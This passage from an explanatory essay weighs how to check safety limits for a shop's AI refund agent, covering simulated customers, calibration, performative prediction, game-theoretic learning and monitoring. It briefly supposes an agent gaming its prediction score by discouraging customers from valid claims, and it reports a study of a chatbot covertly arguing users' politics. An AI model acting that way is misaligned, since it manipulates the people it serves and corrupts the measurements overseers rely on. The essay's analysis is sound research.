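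In the best-known attempt to simulate specific individuals accurately, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about a thousand people in 2024 and built a simulated version of each. Bin Tareaf (2026) reports in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* that these agents reproduced people's survey answers with the highest accuracy reported for such systems, but did worse in economic games where players affect each other. Language models can also predict the overall results of many survey experiments, but Bin Tareaf cites later replications in which simulated participants showed larger effects than real ones and the spread of their answers was wrong in ways that were hard to predict.

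In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) tested a simple kind of digital twin, a simulated copy of one individual. They used three small models (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral, each with 8 billion parameters) to predict how particular people would reply to a post or news article. Showing a model up to 29 of the person's earlier replies worked better than giving it a written description of the person. When one real user answered a post about record temperatures with "LOL", the untrained Llama model predicted a sarcastic remark about "the land of make believe", which roughly matched the user's attitude but not the wording. Some predictions nearly matched the real reply, but the average overlap in wording was low for every model.

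Tests of simulators can overlook mistakes about individuals. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into a simulator running on GPT-5.6 Terra, such as giving simulated users the wrong goal or making them approve broken work, favour one agent or switch language after the first message. They checked which faults four published sets of measures could detect. Two sets detected six, one detected five, and the measures adapted from the Carnegie Mellon study detected none. Some combined scores rose when the simulated users approved broken work.

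The sessions involved building things such as web apps and games, which the Carnegie Mellon measures weren't designed for. Those measures also compare whole populations, so a simulated user with the wrong goal can pass as long as it writes like everyone else. Zhou and colleagues propose checking separately whether the simulator ranks agents correctly, whether simulated users as a group behave like real ones, and whether each simulated user keeps the goals, limits and character of the person it represents. Their measures caught all ten faults, although the researchers had chosen the faults themselves. When they compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, none came first on all three checks.

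### Societies that start well

To test R3, the limit on fraud over a year, the shop would need a simulated society. In August 2026 Bin Tareaf ran groups of agents through five classic experiments with well-known human results. He used twelve open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, including Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

In one experiment, four players receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool pays 0.4 points to every player, so contributing a point raises the group's total by 0.6 points but leaves the contributor 0.6 points worse off. People start by contributing about half their points and drift down to around 15% by the tenth round. Eight of the eleven models with enough data started at about the human level. None finished at the human level, and seven contributed more at the end than at the start.

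The effect of punishment is more worrying for R3. In some runs, players could pay to take points away from others. Punishment of this kind raises contributions among people, but it lowered them in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. The shop hopes that audits and closed accounts will deter fraud, and it could decide to audit less if its simulated society responds to penalties in the wrong direction. However, the penalties in these runs came from fellow players, and customers may see a shop differently. Bin Tareaf notes that his results do not establish how the strongest current models behave, and that the human figures come mostly from Western university participants.

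Details that should make no difference can also change the outcome. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. They described the agents' strategic character either in a paragraph or in a list with the same meaning. With GPT-5.2, agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The layout of the agents' memory of past rounds made little difference, and nobody could have known in advance which detail would matter.

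Ye and colleagues therefore call for robustness audits, in which researchers vary both such choices and the model, then report which conclusions still hold. They would require little checking for a simulation that only suggests hypotheses and the most for one that supports a policy. A claim that fraud will stay below 1% would need as much checking as a policy, so the shop would have to rerun its simulated year with customers described in several formats and played by several models. The shop could not rely on the simulation if R3 failed in any of these versions, and even if R3 held in all of them, the models might still share a mistake about people.

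Results can also change over time. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, measured how often agents gave to a partner they knew nothing about. The rate rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model's name had not changed. The directions of several effects were more stable. For instance, agents kept giving less to a partner with a bad report. A simulated society may therefore be more reliable for predicting which of two audit policies allows less fraud than for estimating how much fraud either allows, but Bin Tareaf's punishment result shows that the direction can be wrong too.

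Researchers have often relied on less demanding checks. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers on simulated societies in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025). In 22 of them, the main evidence was that people or language models judged the behaviour believable. In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), Zhao, Pham and Vincent argue that a believable simulation shows that a result can arise, which is useful for exploring ideas. To predict what a new policy will do, the simulation also has to produce the result for roughly the right reasons. They compare a simulation that doesn't to a barometer, which predicts the weather without causing it. They also found that papers often show that a single agent works, for example that it remembers facts, and treat this as evidence about the society.

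R3 requires the simulation to get the variation in customers' behavior right as well as the average, because customers who cheat in groups are far more likely to break the limit than the same average number cheating independently. None of the 21 simulations that *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed claimed to match people's variation. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of Reddit in which agents followed the crowd more readily than people do. Simulated customers like that would spread a trick for making false claims too fast, while customers as cooperative as those in τ-bench might never try it.

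### Training, calibration and finding failures

Supporters of simulation accept much of this but reply that the models can learn from real people. *AutoSim* (2026) studied simulated users of a search system, who wrote 37.5 words per message where real users wrote 12.8. A program could easily tell the two apart, and still could after rewritten instructions changed the length of the messages. Adjusting the model's weights closed the gap and also removed a bias in the evaluation. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) found that a Qwen model trained on real dialogues was the most lifelike of those it compared, according to both human judges and a detection program. The program easily recognised any simulator involving GPT-4o mini. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes earlier work in which simulators trained on real conversations made assistants look considerably worse, exposing weaknesses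 that more cooperative simulators had hidden.

Training a model to imitate people does not always make it more like them. In the Carnegie Mellon study, four models trained to imitate users or people generally scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, well below the best general-purpose models. Agents did succeed less often with them, but the team attributes this to trouble following the task instructions. In Schwager and colleagues' tests, training brought predicted replies closer to the real ones in English but made almost no difference to their meaning in German. In Luxembourgish, the models learned to write messages of the right length, but the content was further from what people had written. The shop could train a model on its own refund chats, which are at least about the right subject.

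The shop can also calibrate its simulation. It runs a very large simulation and a smaller test with real customers, then corrects the simulated result by the average difference between the two. How far this reduces the number of real customers needed depends on how well the simulator predicts individuals' decisions. Imagine 1,000 real customers, each with a digital twin that reads the same reply, and suppose 12% of each group drop their claims. Counting the real customers alone estimates that share to within about 2.0 percentage points. If twin and customer disagree in only 2% of cases, the corrected simulation is accurate to about 0.9 points. If the twins match the customers only on average, and their individual decisions are unrelated, the correction is uncertain by 2.8 points, and the shop would get a better estimate from the real customers alone.

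The strongest case for simulated customers is that they can find failures even if they don't show how common those failures are. Suppose one real customer in 100 mistypes her order number in a way that makes the agent wrongly tell her that she has no claim. Simulated customers type more carefully and make this mistake once in 2,000 conversations. The simulation then underestimates the failure rate by a factor of 20. But 3,000 simulated conversations have a 78% chance of producing the mistake at least once, and then the shop can fix it.

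This works only for failures that simulated customers provoke. *Lost in Simulation* classifies 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones by who was at fault. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones, and the customer alone in 40% and 62.2%, respectively. Simulation is thus fairly good at exposing mistakes that the agent makes by itself, such as false statements about a deadline, but poor at exposing misunderstandings. This matters for R2, which is meant to protect, among others, customers who misread a vague reply and give up.

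The Carnegie Mellon team suggests that developers compare agents broadly in simulation, then ask people to repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The developers would report whether the ranking of the agents holds. This would help the shop choose between two agents, but not determine whether the better one is good enough.

### How much error the shop can afford

R2 as the shop wrote it allows no failures, so no simulator with any error can establish it. The weaker version allows the agent's replies to raise the share of dropped claims by one percentage point. If a simulation shows a rise of half a point, its error must be less than half a point to establish that the agent meets this limit. The errors measured so far, on the related question of whether an agent completes its task, are mostly between 8 and 20 points. Some of the error might cancel when the shop compares two replies, since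 it could be the same for both, but Chen's results suggest that the error will be largest for customers who are ready to give up.

Even a very good simulator would be hard to verify. To measure the real difference between two replies to within half a percentage point, the shop would need about 32,000 customers in each group, which is eight years of valid claims. By then it would know the difference between those two replies without a simulator. For any other reply, it would have to assume that the simulator's error stayed the same.

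The simulation can be further off without R3 failing if fraud is far below the limit. When the agent audits 45% of claims, R3 holds up to about 1,800 cheats a year, which is just under 2% of the customers who have no valid claim. If a simulation predicts 1%, the real rate can therefore be almost a percentage point higher before R3 fails. If tricks spread among friends, as in the earlier example, R3 fails once each successful cheat inspires 0.9 more. A simulated figure of 0.8 must then be too low by less than 0.1 for R3 to hold, while a figure of 0.5 can be too low by almost 0.4.

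The shop can also check a simulation of fraud far more easily than one of discouraged customers. If 920 people make false claims in a year, randomly auditing 45% of all claims will expose about 414 of them, which is enough to estimate the total to within about 70. A customer who quietly gives up leaves no such record, so the shop has to phone her to find out why.

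## Whether people stay the same once the agent acts

The shop has to fit any model of its customers to data from before the agent started work, when nobody had learned how to get round the agent or how far to trust it. The agent may then change how customers behave, so a simulator that matches last year's customers perfectly could still be wrong about next year's.

The agent can influence one person. For example, a customer might read a reply and conclude that she has no claim. This influence matters most for R2, the rule against talking customers out of valid claims. A whole population can also adapt. Over several months, customers find out how the agent works and tell their friends, and some people who would never have tried a false claim now do. This adaptation matters most for R3, the limit on fraud.

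The shop can measure influence by randomly assigning customers to different replies, but this kind of trial may miss adaptation. If the shop tries a lenient agent on 5% of its customers for a month, few people will deal with it, and word that it is lenient may not spread. If word does spread, it will also reach the other 95%, so fraud may rise in both groups, and the comparison would then show little difference.

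### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that past relationships between economic quantities are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people formed their habits under the old one.

Suppose inflation is usually 2% and unemployment 6%, but in occasional years inflation rises to 4% and unemployment falls to 5%. In those years firms see their prices rise, mistake this for strong demand and hire more people. A government sees these figures and decides to keep inflation at 4%, expecting unemployment to stay at 5%. The figures are accurate, but they come from years when inflation took firms by surprise. Once firms expect 4% inflation, higher prices no longer mislead them, and unemployment returns to 6%.

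The same problem affects the traffic recordings that engineers use to set limits on other drivers' behaviour. Recordings of ordinary traffic show how people drive around other people, but a driver who learns that automated cars always brake has less to fear from cutting in front of one. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who grow more aggressive around self-driving cars, a prediction that older recordings cannot test.

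Lucas wanted economists to build models from things a policy doesn't change, such as people's tastes, and to derive behaviour from those. The refund game did this. A customer dislikes losing her account about equally whatever the audit rate, and her decision whether to cheat follows from that dislike. But the shop then has to know how strong the dislike is and trust her to act on her incentives, and many of the Israeli applicants did not act on theirs.

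### Forecasts that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem a general mathematical form. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges her more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such a prediction performative.

Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people have responded to the model with those settings. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on case z. Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining, which means collecting data under the current model and fitting a new one:

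θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining gives back the same settings. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε | Sensitivity: how far the data can move for each unit of change in the settings |
| γ | Strong convexity: how sharply the loss must curve upwards around the best settings |
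| β | Smoothness: how fast the slope of the loss can change as the settings or the data change |

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. The distance shrinks towards zero if this factor is below 1, which requires people to respond weakly enough. Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which retraining never settles because one of the conditions fails. Neural networks generally fail the condition on γ, but *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without that condition by changing the assumptions about how people respond.

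### A fraud forecast that customers respond to

The shop could use such a forecast for R3. Every quarter it forecasts its yearly rate of fraudulent refunds, and the agent audits more claims when the forecast is high. When the forecast is low, the agent audits fewer claims, customers learn this, and fraud rises. If the shop scores its forecasts by squared error, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges when ε is below 1, meaning that lowering the forecast by one refund leads to less than one extra fraudulent refund.

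The table compares two invented populations. In the first, the actual number is 1,800 minus 0.5 times the forecast. In the second, it is 2,700 minus 1.25 times the forecast.

| Quarter | Weak response (ε = 0.5): forecast / actual | Strong response (ε = 1.25): forecast / actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 / 1,600 | 1,100 / 1,325 |
| 2 | 1,600 / 1,000 | 1,325 / 1,044 |
| 3 | 1,000 / 1,300 | 1,044 / 1,395 |
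| 4 | 1,300 / 1,150 | 1,395 / 956 |
| 5 | 1,150 / 1,225 | 956 / 1,505 |

The forecast error halves each quarter with the weak response but grows by 25% each quarter with the strong one, even though the shop started much closer to the right answer in the strong case.

Both populations have a stable forecast of 1,200 fraudulent refunds. R3 allows fewer than 1,000, so even when retraining works and the forecast becomes accurate, the shop still violates R3. To meet R3, the shop has to choose its audit rate based on how it affects fraud instead of waiting for its forecasts to settle.

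Aiming for the most accurate forecast can also go wrong. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose odds depend on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by 0.2 points for each point added to the forecast. A forecast of 75% is then exactly right. But a forecaster who announces 83% has a smaller squared error on average, because the higher forecast raises the chance of heads to 77% and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. If the shop rewarded its agent for predicting which customers will drop their claims, the agent could improve its score by discouraging those who were already inclined to give up.

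The theory also assumes that the same model always draws the same response. But customers have memories, so an agent whose settings never change may meet more fraud in its twelfth month than in its first. The response must also change gradually as the model changes. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, people switch all at once when the forecast crosses a threshold, and retraining alternates forever between two wrong answers. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), a sudden jump in the response can leave no stable model. The refund game has such a jump, because its customers are identical and all start to cheat once the audit rate falls below 40%.

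The shop also doesn't know ε in advance. From its audits, it can estimate a year's fraudulent refunds to within about 70, and the difference between two years to within about 100. If the shop lowers its forecast by 200 and fraud rises by 100, its estimate of ε is 0.5, give or take 0.5, so after two years of data it still wouldn't know whether its retraining will converge.

### Players who try to predict each other

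In the fraud example, only the shop makes forecasts. An organised group of cheats would study the shop too, so each side would be trying to predict an opponent who was trying to predict it.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, analyse this situation using the game of matching pennies. Two players, Ann and Bob, each turn a coin to heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. They play repeatedly, know only their own payoffs, and learn about each other only from past moves. Both are perfectly rational, so each always chooses the move with the highest expected payoff given their predictions of what the other will do.

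If Ann predicts that Bob will play tails, she plays tails. If Bob predicts well, he foresees this and plays heads, so Ann is wrong. Both can be right only if at least one of them chooses at random and the other knows the odds. But a rational player chooses at random only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to them. For Bob, this means his private payoffs must satisfy an exact equation, whatever he predicts about Ann. Foster and Young assume that chance has shifted the payoffs slightly, so the probability that the payoffs satisfy such an equation is zero.

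This argument covers players who care only about the next round. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead. They prove that when the chance shifts are small, at least one player almost certainly never learns to predict the other, whatever learning method the players use. Play also never settles near a Nash equilibrium. The theorem covers zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their moves, and they note that the result holds for many other games. The shop's contest with the cheats is not zero-sum, but it has the same circularity, because the shop wants to audit when the cheats lie and the cheats want to lie when the shop doesn't audit.

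R3 may still be workable despite the theorem, because it limits a yearly total, and Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may still find regular averages in the players' moves. The shop can also fix its audit rate in software, as in the refund game, instead of adjusting it in response to cheats. Cheats can then predict the odds of an audit perfectly without gaining from it, provided the shop has judged their payoffs correctly.

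*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) reached a related result for players who do know each other's payoffs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had shown in 1993 that players learn to predict each other if each starts out giving some probability to what the other will actually do, a condition called a grain of truth. Nachbar asks whether players could meet this condition just by keeping an open mind.

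Suppose the shop believes each cheat lies at some fixed rate, the cheats believe the shop audits at some fixed rate, and each side is willing to learn the other's rate. The shop then audits more after a bad month, and the cheats lie less after a month of many audits. Neither rate is now fixed, so each side is doing something the other had ruled out. Nachbar shows that the problem is not specific to fixed rates. In many games, no set of strategies that treats the players and their moves even-handedly lets both sides learn to predict every strategy in the set and also find their own best strategy within it. Prediction may still succeed, but open-mindedness cannot guarantee that it will.

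Later work escapes these results by changing an assumption:

- Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, requires players to predict only the moves that sensible opponents would make. Learning then becomes possible in many coordination games, where players gain by acting together, but not in matching pennies.
- In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), players are only almost rational. They keep a hypothesis about their opponents until it fails a test, then adopt another, and they are close to equilibrium most of the time.
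- Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, construct a set of strategies that does contain its own best responses. They use a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that lets programs predict programs like themselves. The oracle can make two options exactly equal in value, so rational players can randomise. A computer can approximate it as closely as desired, but without knowing how close it has come.
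- Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that language-model agents approach equilibrium, but assumes a grain of truth and excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors.

Most of these results are about the long run, but R3 covers a single year. They also describe players who reason far more consistently than most customers do.

### One open conversation and eight weeks of hints

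Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much a chatbot changes individual people's political opinions. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they gave some users a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept the normal version for another eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their opinion.

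| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Shift on a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Typical amount of text about the policy in a conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

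The covert chatbot had few chances to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned. This explains only part of the difference between the effects of the covert and open conversations. For people who did receive a covert argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

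The experiment is a useful test of models that treat a user's beliefs as a state that the agent changes, as Bajcsy and Fisac's does. In the simplest such model, each argument shifts the belief in proportion to its length. A covert conversation should then move opinion by 21 × 54/212, or about 5.3 points. Users had between 1.8 and 3.0 such conversations on average, depending on which side the chatbot argued, so the total should be between 10 and 16 points. The measured shift was 1 point. Fitting the model to the covert conversations instead would make it badly underestimate the effect of the open one. A better model would have to represent whether the person is attending to the subject, as well as how much text about it she has read.

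It would also have to allow for beliefs partly reverting over time. Earlier in the study, users discussed social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Their opinions were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than those of a comparison group, but three weeks later the difference had shrunk to 0.10.

For R2, the open conversation is the closer comparison, because a customer who asks about her refund has raised the subject herself and every reply is about it. The effect may be quite different in size, since people know more about their own parcels than about an unfamiliar policy, but the shop can take little reassurance from the 1-point result. The effect also depends on which language model the shop uses. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models were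 more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. A shop that changes its model would have to measure the effect on customers again.

Velez and colleagues also tracked users' opinions of the chatbot itself. During the first four weeks, before any hidden argument about basic income, average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. By the end, users of the covert version considered it slightly more biased than other users did and were less willing to keep using it, although they had sent about as many messages. The agent therefore changes users' trust in it as well. A discouraging reply that had little effect on new customers might have more effect on those who have come to rely on the agent, or less on those who have become suspicious.

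The participants were paid and knew they were in a study, and the covert instructions were deliberately mild. A company that trained its model to persuade might have a larger effect.

### Models and bounds that include the response

An obvious reply is to put people's responses into the model. For R3, the shop could add a state for what customers believe the audit rate to be. Say they believe it is 45%, the agent has quietly gone down to 30%, and each month's experience closes a fifth of the gap. After n months they believe it is

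30 + 15 × 0.8ⁿ per cent.

This is 42% after one month and 39.6% after two. Cheating pays below 40%, so a one-month trial of the lower rate would find no extra fraud, even though it would start a month later. The model is therefore a good reason for the shop to run a longer trial. But if customers close only a tenth of the gap each month, the extra fraud starts after four months. The shop cannot learn how fast customers adjust from data collected while the rate stayed at 45%, and that speed may also change, for example when customers start using software to file their claims.

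A worst-case bound avoids this problem if it is wide enough to contain every response. The proof of R1, the approval rule, holds whatever customers do, so nothing they learn can invalidate it. The same is true of the rule that the agent pays at most 999 refunds a year without an audit, as long as audits still expose every lie. Such a bound doesn't help with R2, because it would have to include customers who give up after any reply.

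### Monitoring and renewal

The shop can instead assume that customers stay roughly the same and check this while the agent works. If there are normally 40 false claims a month and the agent audits 45% of claims, the audits expose about 18. The shop could set an alarm to sound when audits expose more than 30 false claims in a month, which would happen by chance in fewer than 1% of normal months. If a trick spreads and false claims double to 80, the alarm has about an 82% chance of sounding that month. By the end of the month, the agent will have paid about 44 false claims, and the shop can then switch to auditing every claim.

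This works because the change is visible, fairly slow, and leaves the shop with a safe fallback. If shared software revealed the trick to all 92,000 customers without a valid claim in the same month, the agent would pay more than 50,000 false claims before the monthly count. The agent normally pays about 12 refunds a day without an audit, so the shop could use a software limit to stop it at 50 and have a person check the claims. The shop would then lose at most 50 refunds before somebody investigates, however fast the trick spreads.

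A guarantee can also carry an expiry date, an idea that fits Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal to authorise an AI only for a limited period. The date depends on how far the last measurement was from the limit and how fast people might change:

months of validity = (limit − highest value consistent with the measurement) / fastest monthly change.

If the shop's audits put fraud at 600 refunds a year, give or take 70, and the shop assumes the figure can rise by at most 50 a month, the guarantee for R3 lasts (1,000 − 670)/50, or about six and a half months. That assumption comes from past experience, so Lucas's objection applies to it too. Renewing the guarantee limits the damage, because fresh audits will show whether fraud rose faster than the shop assumed. Audits should continue all year, since cheats who knew that the shop measured fraud only in March could behave well that month.

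The guarantee is much harder to renew for the weaker version of R2, which lets the agent's replies raise the share of dropped claims by at most one percentage point. Suppose a trial finds a rise of 0.2 points, accurate to within 0.5 points, and the true rise can grow by 0.05 points a month. The true rise could already be 0.7 points, so the guarantee lasts (1 − 0.7)/0.05 = 6 months, but the shop needs eight years to run a trial that accurate.
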